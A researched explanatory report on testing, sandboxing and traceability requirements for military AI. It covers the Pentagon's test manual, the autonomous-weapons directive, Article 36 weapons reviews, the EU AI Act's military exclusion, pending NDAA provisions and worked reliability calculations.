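# Assurance requirements for military AI: testing, sandboxing and traceability

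## What defence agencies mean by assurance, and what gives a requirement force

In defence, assurance means using evidence to give justified confidence that a system will behave as required in its intended use. For an aircraft or a missile, most of that evidence comes from tests, which armed forces have run under settled rules for decades. Those rules are poorly suited to AI-enabled systems, meaning military systems in which at least one function depends on an AI model. Defence ministries have responded with principles, internal directives, laws and contract terms. These may all call for the same test report, but they differ greatly in force, depending on who has to produce the report, who checks it, whether an official can formally set the requirement aside (a waiver), and what happens if the report never arrives.

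### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose an air force buys a model that finds vehicles in drone video. The model draws a box around each vehicle, and an analyst looks at the boxes and decides what to report.

Test and evaluation means running the model under set conditions and judging the results against stated criteria. Two common criteria are precision and recall, both of which appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the operational-test rules for AI at the Pentagon. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also uses the name Department of War.) Precision is the share of the model's boxes that really contain a vehicle. Recall is the share of real vehicles that get a box. If the test footage contains 200 vehicles and the model draws 180 boxes, 162 of them correct, then

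precision = 162 / 180 = 0.90 and recall = 162 / 200 = 0.81.

The model missed 38 vehicles and raised 18 false alarms. Whether that is good enough depends on how the model is used. A false alarm in a traffic count wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time, but it may lead to deaths if the model's detections are used to compile a list of targets.

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves the real task. If the specification requires a recall of 0.80, this model passes verification. It could still fail validation if, for instance, the specification left out motorcycles and the opposing force uses them. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in a different sense when they speak of a "validation dataset", which is the data they use to tune a model during development.

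Under the manual, that tuning data must be kept separate from the training data, and both must be kept separate from a test dataset that developers and testers share. The manual also requires an independent test dataset that the developers never receive, that has no items in common with the other datasets, and that includes conditions outside the training data. This dataset gives more useful evidence than the others because developers cannot fit a model, even by accident, to footage they do not have.

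The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes two traditional phases of testing. Developmental test happens during engineering, to find faults and check specifications. Operational test puts the system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, to judge whether it is effective and suitable. For the vehicle finder, engineers do developmental testing when they measure recall on recorded clips. Operational testing could be a week in which ordinary analysts use it on live feeds while tired and short of bandwidth. For aircraft, the phases did not overlap, and a system that failed its operational test went back to the engineers.

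The air force may try the model in a sandbox before or between the two kinds of test. A sandbox is an isolated or bounded environment where mistakes do not affect operations, such as a server that replays old footage or a closed flying range.

Traceability is the ability to follow an output or error back to its inputs, model version, data, tests and human decisions. If the model labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, somebody should be able to find the frame, the model version that was running and the footage used to develop that version. The manual's glossary defines "traceable" more loosely, focusing on staff having an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and on auditable methods and data sources. A programme could meet that definition and still be unable to reconstruct how a single error happened, though the manual separately requires test plans to track data and model versions.

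An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For example, the claim might be that the vehicle finder is good enough for analysts who monitor desert roads in daylight, with test results supporting each part of the claim.

### Why learned models strain ordinary testing

Programmers write the decision logic of ordinary software, so a tester can read a rule and choose inputs that probe it. The vehicle finder's logic comes from patterns in its training footage, and no specification lists, pixel by pixel, what counts as a lorry. Chance also affects training, and under the Department of Defense manual, testers must allow for the possibility that the same training data will produce different models on different runs. Test results therefore apply to one trained version of a model and are limited evidence about the design in general.

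They also belong to the conditions of the test. The recall of 0.81 above is an average, and an average can hide a lot. Suppose 150 of the 200 vehicles were in desert footage, where the model found 147, and 50 were in snow, where it found 15. Recall is then 0.98 in the desert and 0.30 in snow. Overall recall is the sum, over conditions, of each condition's share of the vehicles times the recall there:

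0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.81.

In a theatre where nine in ten vehicles are in snow, the same model's overall score becomes 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.30, or about 0.37, even though the software has not changed. Engineers call the range of conditions in which tests have shown a system to work its operating envelope, and nobody knows exactly where a learned model's envelope ends. The National Academies committee was certain that models in the field will encounter conditions missing from their training data. In another chapter, *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), it wrote that a score is operationally valid only if the training data represent the conditions of use. An opponent can also paint or cover vehicles to make the model misidentify them.

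Retraining the model on footage of snow is the obvious remedy, but it may lower recall in the desert, and the old desert results don't apply to the retrained model. Even without retraining, engineers may have to compress a model to fit a drone's computer, and the manual has testers consider how this affects performance. For systems whose output can lead to lethal effects, the National Academies committee agreed with the Pentagon's test office that every substantive update needs an operational test before fielding. It suggested a "mini-OT", possibly in simulation, with testing proportional to the change.

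Faster evaluation helps up to a point. In Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to drone footage, one developer cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, according to the same committee. But the tools measured the accuracy of a model in isolation, not the performance of the whole system, including the analyst.

All this blurs the old phases. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), now defines developmental testing as a continuum that runs through operations and sustainment. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, expects evaluation to go beyond the conditions tested and give a broader account of a model's limits and risks, and it expects cost and schedule to change accordingly. How much testing is enough remains an open question. The manual partly answers it by requiring a programme manager to set, in advance, the criteria that will trigger new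 tests after fielding.

### Four rungs of obligation

A requirement to do any of this can sit on one of four rungs.

| Rung | Whom it binds | Who can set it aside | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principle | Whoever adopts it | The adopter, at any time | Criticism |
| Internal directive | Officials and units of the ministry | An official with that power, or the ministry's leadership | Refusal of an approval; discipline |
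| Statute | The ministry, including its head | The legislature; officials only where the statute allows | A block on production; pressure from the legislature, including over money |
| Contract | The supplier and the government | The parties, by agreement | Contract remedies, such as termination |

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI began as the weakest kind of requirement. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, which suggests that a principle carries little weight by itself. But a principle can gain force. The 2024 manual requires programmes to document in their test strategy how a system meets the ethical principles, so an official who ignores them breaks a rule.

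The manual and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons are both on the second rung. The manual binds every part of the department. For systems on an oversight list, only the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, can approve an exception. For other systems, the manual names no such outside approver. It contains no penalties and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which covers developmental testing, is less binding still. It is a guidebook that offers advice on matters such as emergent behaviour and users' trust in a system.

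Congress set up the test office in 1983 because it was concerned that the Pentagon had no clear, independent view of how its weapons performed, CBS News reported. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the office's work legal force by barring a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing. The director must approve the test plan in writing and afterwards report whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The committees of Congress receive that report in the same form as the Secretary of Defense. The contractor's employees may not take part in the test, except in roles they would fill in combat, and an assessment based on simulation alone does not count. The only express waiver, a narrow one, lets the director hire an adviser who worked on the system after a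 written finding of impartiality, which the Inspector General then reviews.

The statute is strict, but it probably would not cover the vehicle finder. It applies to major weapon systems, and the National Academies committee noted that Maven's capabilities joined larger programmes after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process. The statute also controls production more than use. The Pentagon can field a system early, as long as the director reports "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Limiting production makes sense for missiles but does much less to control software, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

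The gap between the second and third rungs became visible in May 2025, when the Secretary of Defense ordered the test office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examines the order and its effects. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that by February 2026 the office's oversight list held 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. GAO left Congress to consider whether such programmes need an explicit requirement of their own. Public reporting was also vulnerable, because Section 4171 guarantees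 reports to the committees but does not mention the public. By August 2026 the office had taken all its public reports off its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

The air force needs a contract to secure a right to see a supplier's training data, because neither the manual nor section 4171 provides one. The manual has test organisations work with the programme manager on terms that secure access to training data, trained models and safety documents. Other kinds of policy are also applied through contracts. In October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on AI purchases, in support of presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

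### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also obliges each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports 175 parties as of June 2025. China, France and Germany are among them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign.

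The United States and Israel do carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 states a rule of customary law, which would bind it regardless of the treaty. The legal scholar Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that a narrower duty binds every state anyway, because the customary obligation to ensure respect for the laws of war already requires a check before fielding. Far fewer states are known to review new weapons than either position would require. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate of fewer than 20. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret and with no outside check. Some governments proposed an international review body while negotiating the protocol, but the idea found little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

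The vehicle finder may need a review even though it is not a weapon. Buchan counts AI tools that help to select targets as "means of warfare", even where humans take the final decision, but excludes tools that only map terrain or help with navigation. On that view, the need for a review depends on whether the finder's boxes are used in targeting. The American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so a vehicle finder that is not an integral part of one might not need a review under it.

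Reviewers are mostly lawyers who depend on test data, and a single accuracy figure is of little use to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in its guide that a weapon may pass when used in one way and fail when used in another, so reviewers need results for each expected use and condition. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer can turn such results into conditions of use for commanders. For the vehicle finder, a reviewer would need separate figures for desert and snow, rather than the single figure of 0.81, to support restricting it to the desert.

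Good results may not be enough either. Buchan writes that without an explanation of why a model distinguishes correctly, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". If the engineers cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer may limit it to defensive use or to stable environments, require direct human control, or reject it. A buyer also cannot rely on the manufacturer's or another state's view of whether the system is legal.

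Views differ on when an updated weapon needs a new review. Australia intends to extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as turning defensive cyber software into a tool that pursues enemies on their own networks. Buchan's test works well for changes of function but is harder to apply to a retrained vehicle finder, which does the same job but may make different mistakes. Only fresh tests would reveal whether that change was material.

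### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, provides no outside check on AI systems in so far as their use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes such use from the Act, for private suppliers as well as ministries. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, taken from the Act's preamble, gives the reasons: defence policy has its own place in the EU treaties, and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework". In that framework, the main rule for new weapons before they reach the battlefield is Article 36, under which states review their own weapons. A European ministry that buys the vehicle finder for its drones is therefore constrained mainly by its own test rules and its own lawyers.

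The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for the purposes it lists, so if the supplier also sells the model to a city for traffic counts, that use falls within the Act. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a compliance vendor's guide, gives the same interpretation and dates the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. Negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stages of their talks. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, expects its boundary to cause problems because national security falls outside the Act, public security falls within it, and the two are hard to tell apart. A border force that flies the same drones with the same model could therefore fall inside or outside the Act.

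## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the Pentagon has had an internal rule for weapons that choose their own targets. The 2023 version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, permits such weapons but requires realistic tests for all of them and, for some, the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The aim is to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The term means any use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

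### Which weapons the directive covers

Most of the directive depends on whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can call it off. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A missile sent after a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific group.

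The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile, provided that an operator decides what to attack. The vehicle finder described earlier would fall into this category if the crew of an armed drone used it to pick targets. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the finder on an unarmed drone, probably even if analysts used its boxes to compile a target list. It also excludes cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the Pentagon's definitions and observes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

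### What the tests have to show

Section 4171 of Title 10 requires operational tests only for major weapon programmes. But the directive's testing rules apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon or whether the independent test office oversees it. The service that owns the weapon must verify and validate its hardware and software, then put it through realistic developmental and operational tests that allow for an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and probe repeatedly for cyber weaknesses. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

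The tests must also give confidence that the weapon will complete an attack within the period and area that the commander intends, and within any other operational constraints. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

The directive sets no numerical pass mark. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which the directive does not specify.

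There is a case for leaving the number out, since one figure could hardly suit both a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town. But somebody still has to decide how much testing is enough, and the amounts can differ enormously. Suppose a weapon makes 60 test flights and never attacks the wrong target. If the true chance of a wrong attack is p per flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of 60 clean flights is

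(1 − p)^60.

At the usual 95% confidence level, 60 clean flights cannot rule out a weapon that attacks the wrong target on about 4.9% of flights, or almost one in twenty. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean flights. The directive sensibly ties the standard to the harm a mistake could do, but it leaves officials to decide which of these results would meet it.

### An invented munition meets the reviewers

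Suppose the army wants a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. A crew marks a search area of 5 km by 5 km on a map, sets a 40-minute limit and launches the munition. An onboard model is used to detect mobile missile launchers, and the munition dives on the first one recognised. The operator can call it off while the radio link works, but does not confirm the target.

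"Mobile missile launchers" is a type of target, so this munition is autonomous. Adding a second mode, in which the operator confirms each target, would not change that, because the review rules also cover weapons that have both modes. The army then has to check whether the munition can skip the senior reviews. Purely semi-autonomous weapons skip them, and so do autonomous weapons intended for these uses:

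- defending bases or platforms with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and only against materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
- defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and only against materiel;
- applying non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

None of these exemptions covers a munition that hunts launchers in enemy territory. The same munition might qualify if the army proposed using it to ram drones swarming towards a staffed base, with an operator supervising. Exemption depends on the intended use, and commanders need the senior approvals to use an exempt weapon for anything else.

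A service can decide that its weapon is exempt from review without the reviewers' agreement. The directive tells the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to ensure that Pentagon guidance requires a written record of that decision. A working group from offices across the department will advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. If a service wrongly classifies a weapon as exempt, the people best placed to notice the mistake might therefore not see it.

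The first review of the munition comes before formal development. For the largest programmes this means Milestone B, the decision point for starting that development, and for others the stage after the preliminary design review. The army has little hardware to test at this point, so most of its evidence is designs and plans. The army would show how a commander sets the search box, the time limit and the type of target, and what the munition does at minute 40 or when jamming makes it lose its position. It would also have to explain how the recognition software and the plan for using the munition protect, for example, a fuel tanker that looks like a launcher from above.

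Before fielding, the army needs results for the second review, which could include a report on flights by ordinary crews against decoys, camouflage and jamming. The army would also have to show that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly, perhaps by fixing a tendency to dive on tankers that was found in testing. Crews would have to show that they understand the status display and can switch functions on and off. "Fielding" covers any operational use, including of prototypes, so the army would still need the review if it sent the munition to war as an experiment.

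| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the actual controls, tactics and training |
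| Time and area limits | The design respects them | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and plan of use account for it | No separate item |
| Testing | A plan, as strict as the possible harm requires | An assessment under realistic conditions; proof of rapid reprogramming |
| Failures and tampering | Safeguards in the design | Working safeguards and a monitoring regime |
| AI ethical principles | Plans for consistency | Consistency in deployment and use |
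| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The two omissions from the right-hand column are a little surprising. The directive's general policy still requires tests to build confidence in the time and area limits, so a careful reviewer would look for that evidence in the test report. But the checklist for the second review includes neither that evidence nor measured results on fuel tankers.

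All three officials must approve at each stage. If any of them does not, the directive's flow chart ends at "Do not develop or field the system." The directive lists no penalty for a service that goes ahead anyway.

### Retesting after a change

The approval covers the weapon the officials reviewed. After the initial operational test, the directive calls for testing any further change to make sure that critical safety features still work, using automated tools and simulation where feasible. It describes some of these changes in terms of "operating states" and the transitions between them. A munition, for example, might have four states: searching, tracking, diving and aborting. If it originally destroyed itself after every abort and a software update lets it go back to searching, the update adds a transition, and the test office may require a new operational test of the whole system.

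This scheme works best for logic that programmers write by hand. Retraining the recognition model adds no states or transitions, yet it may change which vehicles the munition attacks. The general duty to retest still applies, and the service must monitor whether changes to the design or operating environment require more tests. How much testing a retrained model needs is a matter of judgement.

The army must seek both approvals from the senior reviewers again if the munition's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the original approval, so that they fall outside its scope. Using a munition in a city when it was approved for the desert would very likely require a new review. It is much less clear whether retraining a model would, and the directive gives no measure of how large a difference must be to count as substantial.

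### Can anyone verify "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

Both reviews begin with the requirement that a weapon's design allow the people in charge of it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the directive's best-known phrase. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A tester can measure whether the munition stays inside its box, but has no obvious way to measure whether a level of judgment is appropriate.

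The usual reply is that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and its use. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive's wording as requiring human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but not manual control. A person might assess the surroundings and launch the weapon, which could then operate by itself. On this reading, the directive does not require a human to approve each attack, and its definition of an autonomous weapon would make little sense if it did. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that an operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text contains no such rule.

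The reply is persuasive as an argument against a single definition for all weapons. An operator has no time to think about each shot when a gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas the loitering munition may be in the air for 40 minutes. Requiring an operator to confirm every target would make the gun useless or lead the operator to approve targets by reflex.

It is less persuasive as an answer to the complaint about verification, because the required level can vary between weapons and still be specific for each one. For the munition, the army could require the commander to check images of the search box taken within the past half hour. It could also require operators to abort in at least 19 of 20 trials in which a bus drives up to the target. A tester could fail the munition on either criterion. The directive doesn't require the army to write criteria like these, though some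 of its other requirements, such as readable controls and clear procedures for deactivation, are easier to test.

The directive starts to address this problem by requiring the under secretary for research and engineering and the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues most of the Pentagon's AI guidance, to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI ethical principles. The first principle asks staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". If these officials wrote such requirements for each kind of weapon, they would resolve most of the objection. Until then, "appropriate levels" means whatever three senior officials accept in a given case, and outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

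The word "allow" also limits the requirement. The munition's design must make human judgement possible, but it doesn't have to ensure that a tired crew exercises it. The directive covers use separately and requires commanders and operators to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

### Waivers and the duty to tell Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need or put a time limit on a waiver.

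A waiver removes only the senior reviews. Other parts of the directive require the army to test the weapon and review its legality, so it would still have to do both before rushing the munition into a war. However, senior officials outside the army verify at the second review that the tests and the legal review have happened. For a weapon that the independent test office does not oversee, a waiver would therefore remove much of the outside check on whether the army had met these requirements.

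Congress has responded with three reporting requirements, which Basumallik and colleagues trace through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the rationale and state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may attach a classified annex.

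The notice comes after the decision, and section 1061 gives Congress no power to block the waiver. If the army expected to need a waiver for six months and then kept using the munition for two years, the section would not require a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend amending it to require one, and they warn that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports. A service's decision that its weapon is exempt from review is not a waiver, so section 1061 does not require notice of it.

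### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. A few months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop its contractual ban on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum calls for the directive to account for AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and for AI systems to respect the chain of command, but these aims barely indicate which tests or approvals might change.

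The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of 8 December 2026, no revised text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without publishing it. If it did revise the directive, the 2024 law entitles the defence committees to a briefing but does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone else.

Before the deadline, people who follow the policy disagreed about how much to worry. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the secretary to ask what was going into the update and told NOTUS he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, the former official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried. He said he and his colleagues had drafted it to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That trust seems reasonable for failures that waste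 munitions or endanger the crews who launch them, but less so for errors that harm only civilians, which a force may discover late or not at all. Horowitz did see a role for Congress in requiring by law that humans make the decision to use force.

### The House and Senate proposals

Both chambers addressed the subject in their drafts of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The House version leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year from enactment to update its policy and requires procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, lists this as section 1524 and notes that the review also covers AI-enabled targeting and planning systems. The review could therefore include something like the vehicle finder, which the directive probably doesn't cover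 when it runs on an unarmed drone.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has sections on policy for autonomous weapons and AI (1647) and on human oversight of the use of force (1653). According to Liang, the committee's text would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record its target-selection data and logic. A tester could check each of these requirements on the loitering munition, and the records would help investigators after a mistaken strike. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted a description of the bill that also mentions a central repository for incident reports, which Liang says would cover near misses as well as failures.

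The Senate draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as NOTUS pointed out, does not specify what that judgment would involve. But it would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" such judgment, while the directive requires only a design that allows it. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would in effect ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without such judgment. A commander who launched the munition without looking at the search box might therefore comply with the directive's design rule but break the proposed law. The bill would also ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

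The draft also has weaknesses. It relies on the independent test office to ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The draft also does not address the directive's waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the waiver would survive. Officials can normally set aside a statutory duty only where the statute lets them, so omitting the waiver might abolish it, even if the senators did not intend that.

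Senators Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff had also introduced bills. Kelly's *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) concerned human judgement in the use of force. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones.

LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that the Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to end debate on taking up its version of the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its version eight days later. Negotiators then worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's text, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December.

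The committee's announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether the negotiated bill kept the Senate's framework, the House's instruction to update the directive, or neither. The contents list of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes several provisions on testing, among them regional test hubs, test corridors for small drones, and a section on the independent test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". That last heading suggests that Congress may be responding to the removal of the office's public reports. On 8 December the text was still a bill, and it could not bind the Pentagon until both chambers passed it and it became law.

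## The Pentagon's test framework for AI-enabled systems

The directive on autonomous weapons requires "sufficient confidence" from tests but does not explain how testers should reach it. Much of the Pentagon's advice on how to test AI comes from the CDAO, which published four test frameworks in May 2024. They are guidance, so a programme may ignore them. Two instructions and a manual are binding, but they only partly overlap with the frameworks.

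### Four kinds of testing

CDAO (2024) presented the frameworks as a way to build trust in AI-enabled systems. They cover the AI model by itself, the model as part of a larger system, the people who work with that system, and the use of the whole system on missions. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides, briefly defines each. The vehicle finder described earlier, which draws boxes around vehicles in drone video for an analyst, shows why a programme would want all four.

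Model testing means evaluating and documenting the model and its data. Typical measures are precision, recall and robustness, which is how well the scores hold up when somebody degrades or tampers with the images. Testers can also check calibration. If the finder gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.9 and only 60 contain a vehicle, the model is overconfident, and an officer who has the software forward boxes with that score will receive four times as many errors as expected. The main strength of model testing is volume. A computer can score thousands of clips overnight, so testers can break the results down by terrain, vehicle type and time of day. They might find that the model misses motorcycles at dusk, a fault that would be easy to overlook in a live exercise with only two or three motorcycles.

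Systems integration testing examines the reliability, functionality, compatibility and security of the model when it runs inside the full system. Testers measure, for example, the delay between camera and screen, the share of frames dropped by the software, and the time between crashes. If the finder's boxes reach the map display two seconds late, a lorry moving at 15 metres per second will appear 30 metres behind its actual position. Model testers would miss this fault because they score boxes against stored frames, so display delays don't affect the score.

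Human systems integration testing looks at whether the system helps people to understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. Testers can measure workload, the time people take to decide, and their errors with and without the tool. They can also check whether people trust the tool about as much as it deserves. Suppose analysts find 90% of vehicles without the finder. With it, they accept every correct box, which gives them the 81% of vehicles that the model detects. If they keep searching the rest of the picture, they might find four-fifths of the vehicles it missed, for a total of

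0.81 + 0.19 × 0.80 ≈ 0.96.

If they come to rely on the boxes and barely look elsewhere, they might find only one-fifth of the missed vehicles:

0.81 + 0.19 × 0.20 ≈ 0.85.

In the second case, the unit performs worse than it did before it had the tool, even though the model and software work exactly as they did in the first.

Operational testing adds representative missions and realistic adversaries. It measures mission results, such as the share of convoys that analysts report before the convoys leave the area. It can also expose a mismatch between test footage and real patrols. The finder raised 18 false alarms in footage with 200 vehicles, or six an hour if the footage lasted three hours. At that rate, on a 20-hour patrol that passes only ten vehicles, the finder would draw about eight correct boxes and 120 false ones, and its precision would fall from 0.90 to about 0.06. Model testers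 could have predicted this drop only from footage in which vehicles are as rare as they are on patrol. They would have had more trouble predicting what enemy drivers do once they know about the drones, such as parking under trees or setting out decoys.

If a programme runs only the operational test, engineers will struggle to explain a bad result. If the unit misses a convoy, the model may have failed to detect it, the video may have arrived late, or the analyst may have stopped looking at the boxes after a hundred false alarms. Results from the other three kinds of testing help engineers work out which of these happened.

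### What the JATIC tools automate

CDAO also runs a software programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). According to CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, JATIC's products address model testing, reproducibility, traceability and the maturity of AI test software.

For the vehicle finder, a tool that automates model testing could add slightly more fog to every clip on each run and record how fast recall falls. A tool for reproducibility would save the data, settings and random seeds so a second team could rerun the test and get the same figure. For traceability, the software would store each score with the model version and dataset that produced it.

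The maturity of the test software matters because a fault in the scoring code can let a bad model pass. The scoring code sets how closely a box must fit a vehicle to count as a detection. If one team's code accepts any box that touches the vehicle and another's requires a close fit, the teams will report different recall for the same model. Shared, well-tested code avoids this problem, but it mostly helps with the first kind of testing, because a script can't measure whether tired analysts rely too heavily on the boxes.

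### How many trials are enough

Testers can also reverse the calculation for the loitering munition's 60 clean flights, choosing the reliability they want to show and working out how many trials they need. Suppose the air force worries that the finder will label ambulances as armoured vehicles. One trial is one drone pass over an ambulance, and a wrong label is a failure. The air force wants 95% confidence that the finder gets at least 99% of passes right.

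Call the required reliability R, the confidence C and the number of trials n. If the finder's true reliability were only just R, the chance of n passes without a failure would be Rⁿ. Testers want a finder that poor to have at most a 1 − C chance of getting through, so they need

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the air force needs 299 passes without a failure. Each extra nine in the reliability, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the required number of passes by about ten.

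| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Clean trials, one terrain | Four terrains, each shown separately | Total if engineers then update the model once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 116 | 232 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,196 | 2,392 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 11,980 | 23,960 |

To show that the finder is 99% reliable in desert, snow, forest and city, the air force needs 299 passes without a mistake in each terrain. If it split 300 passes evenly among the four and the finder made no mistakes, it could claim 99% reliability only for an even mix of them. For snow alone, the 75 passes would support a claim of only about 96%.

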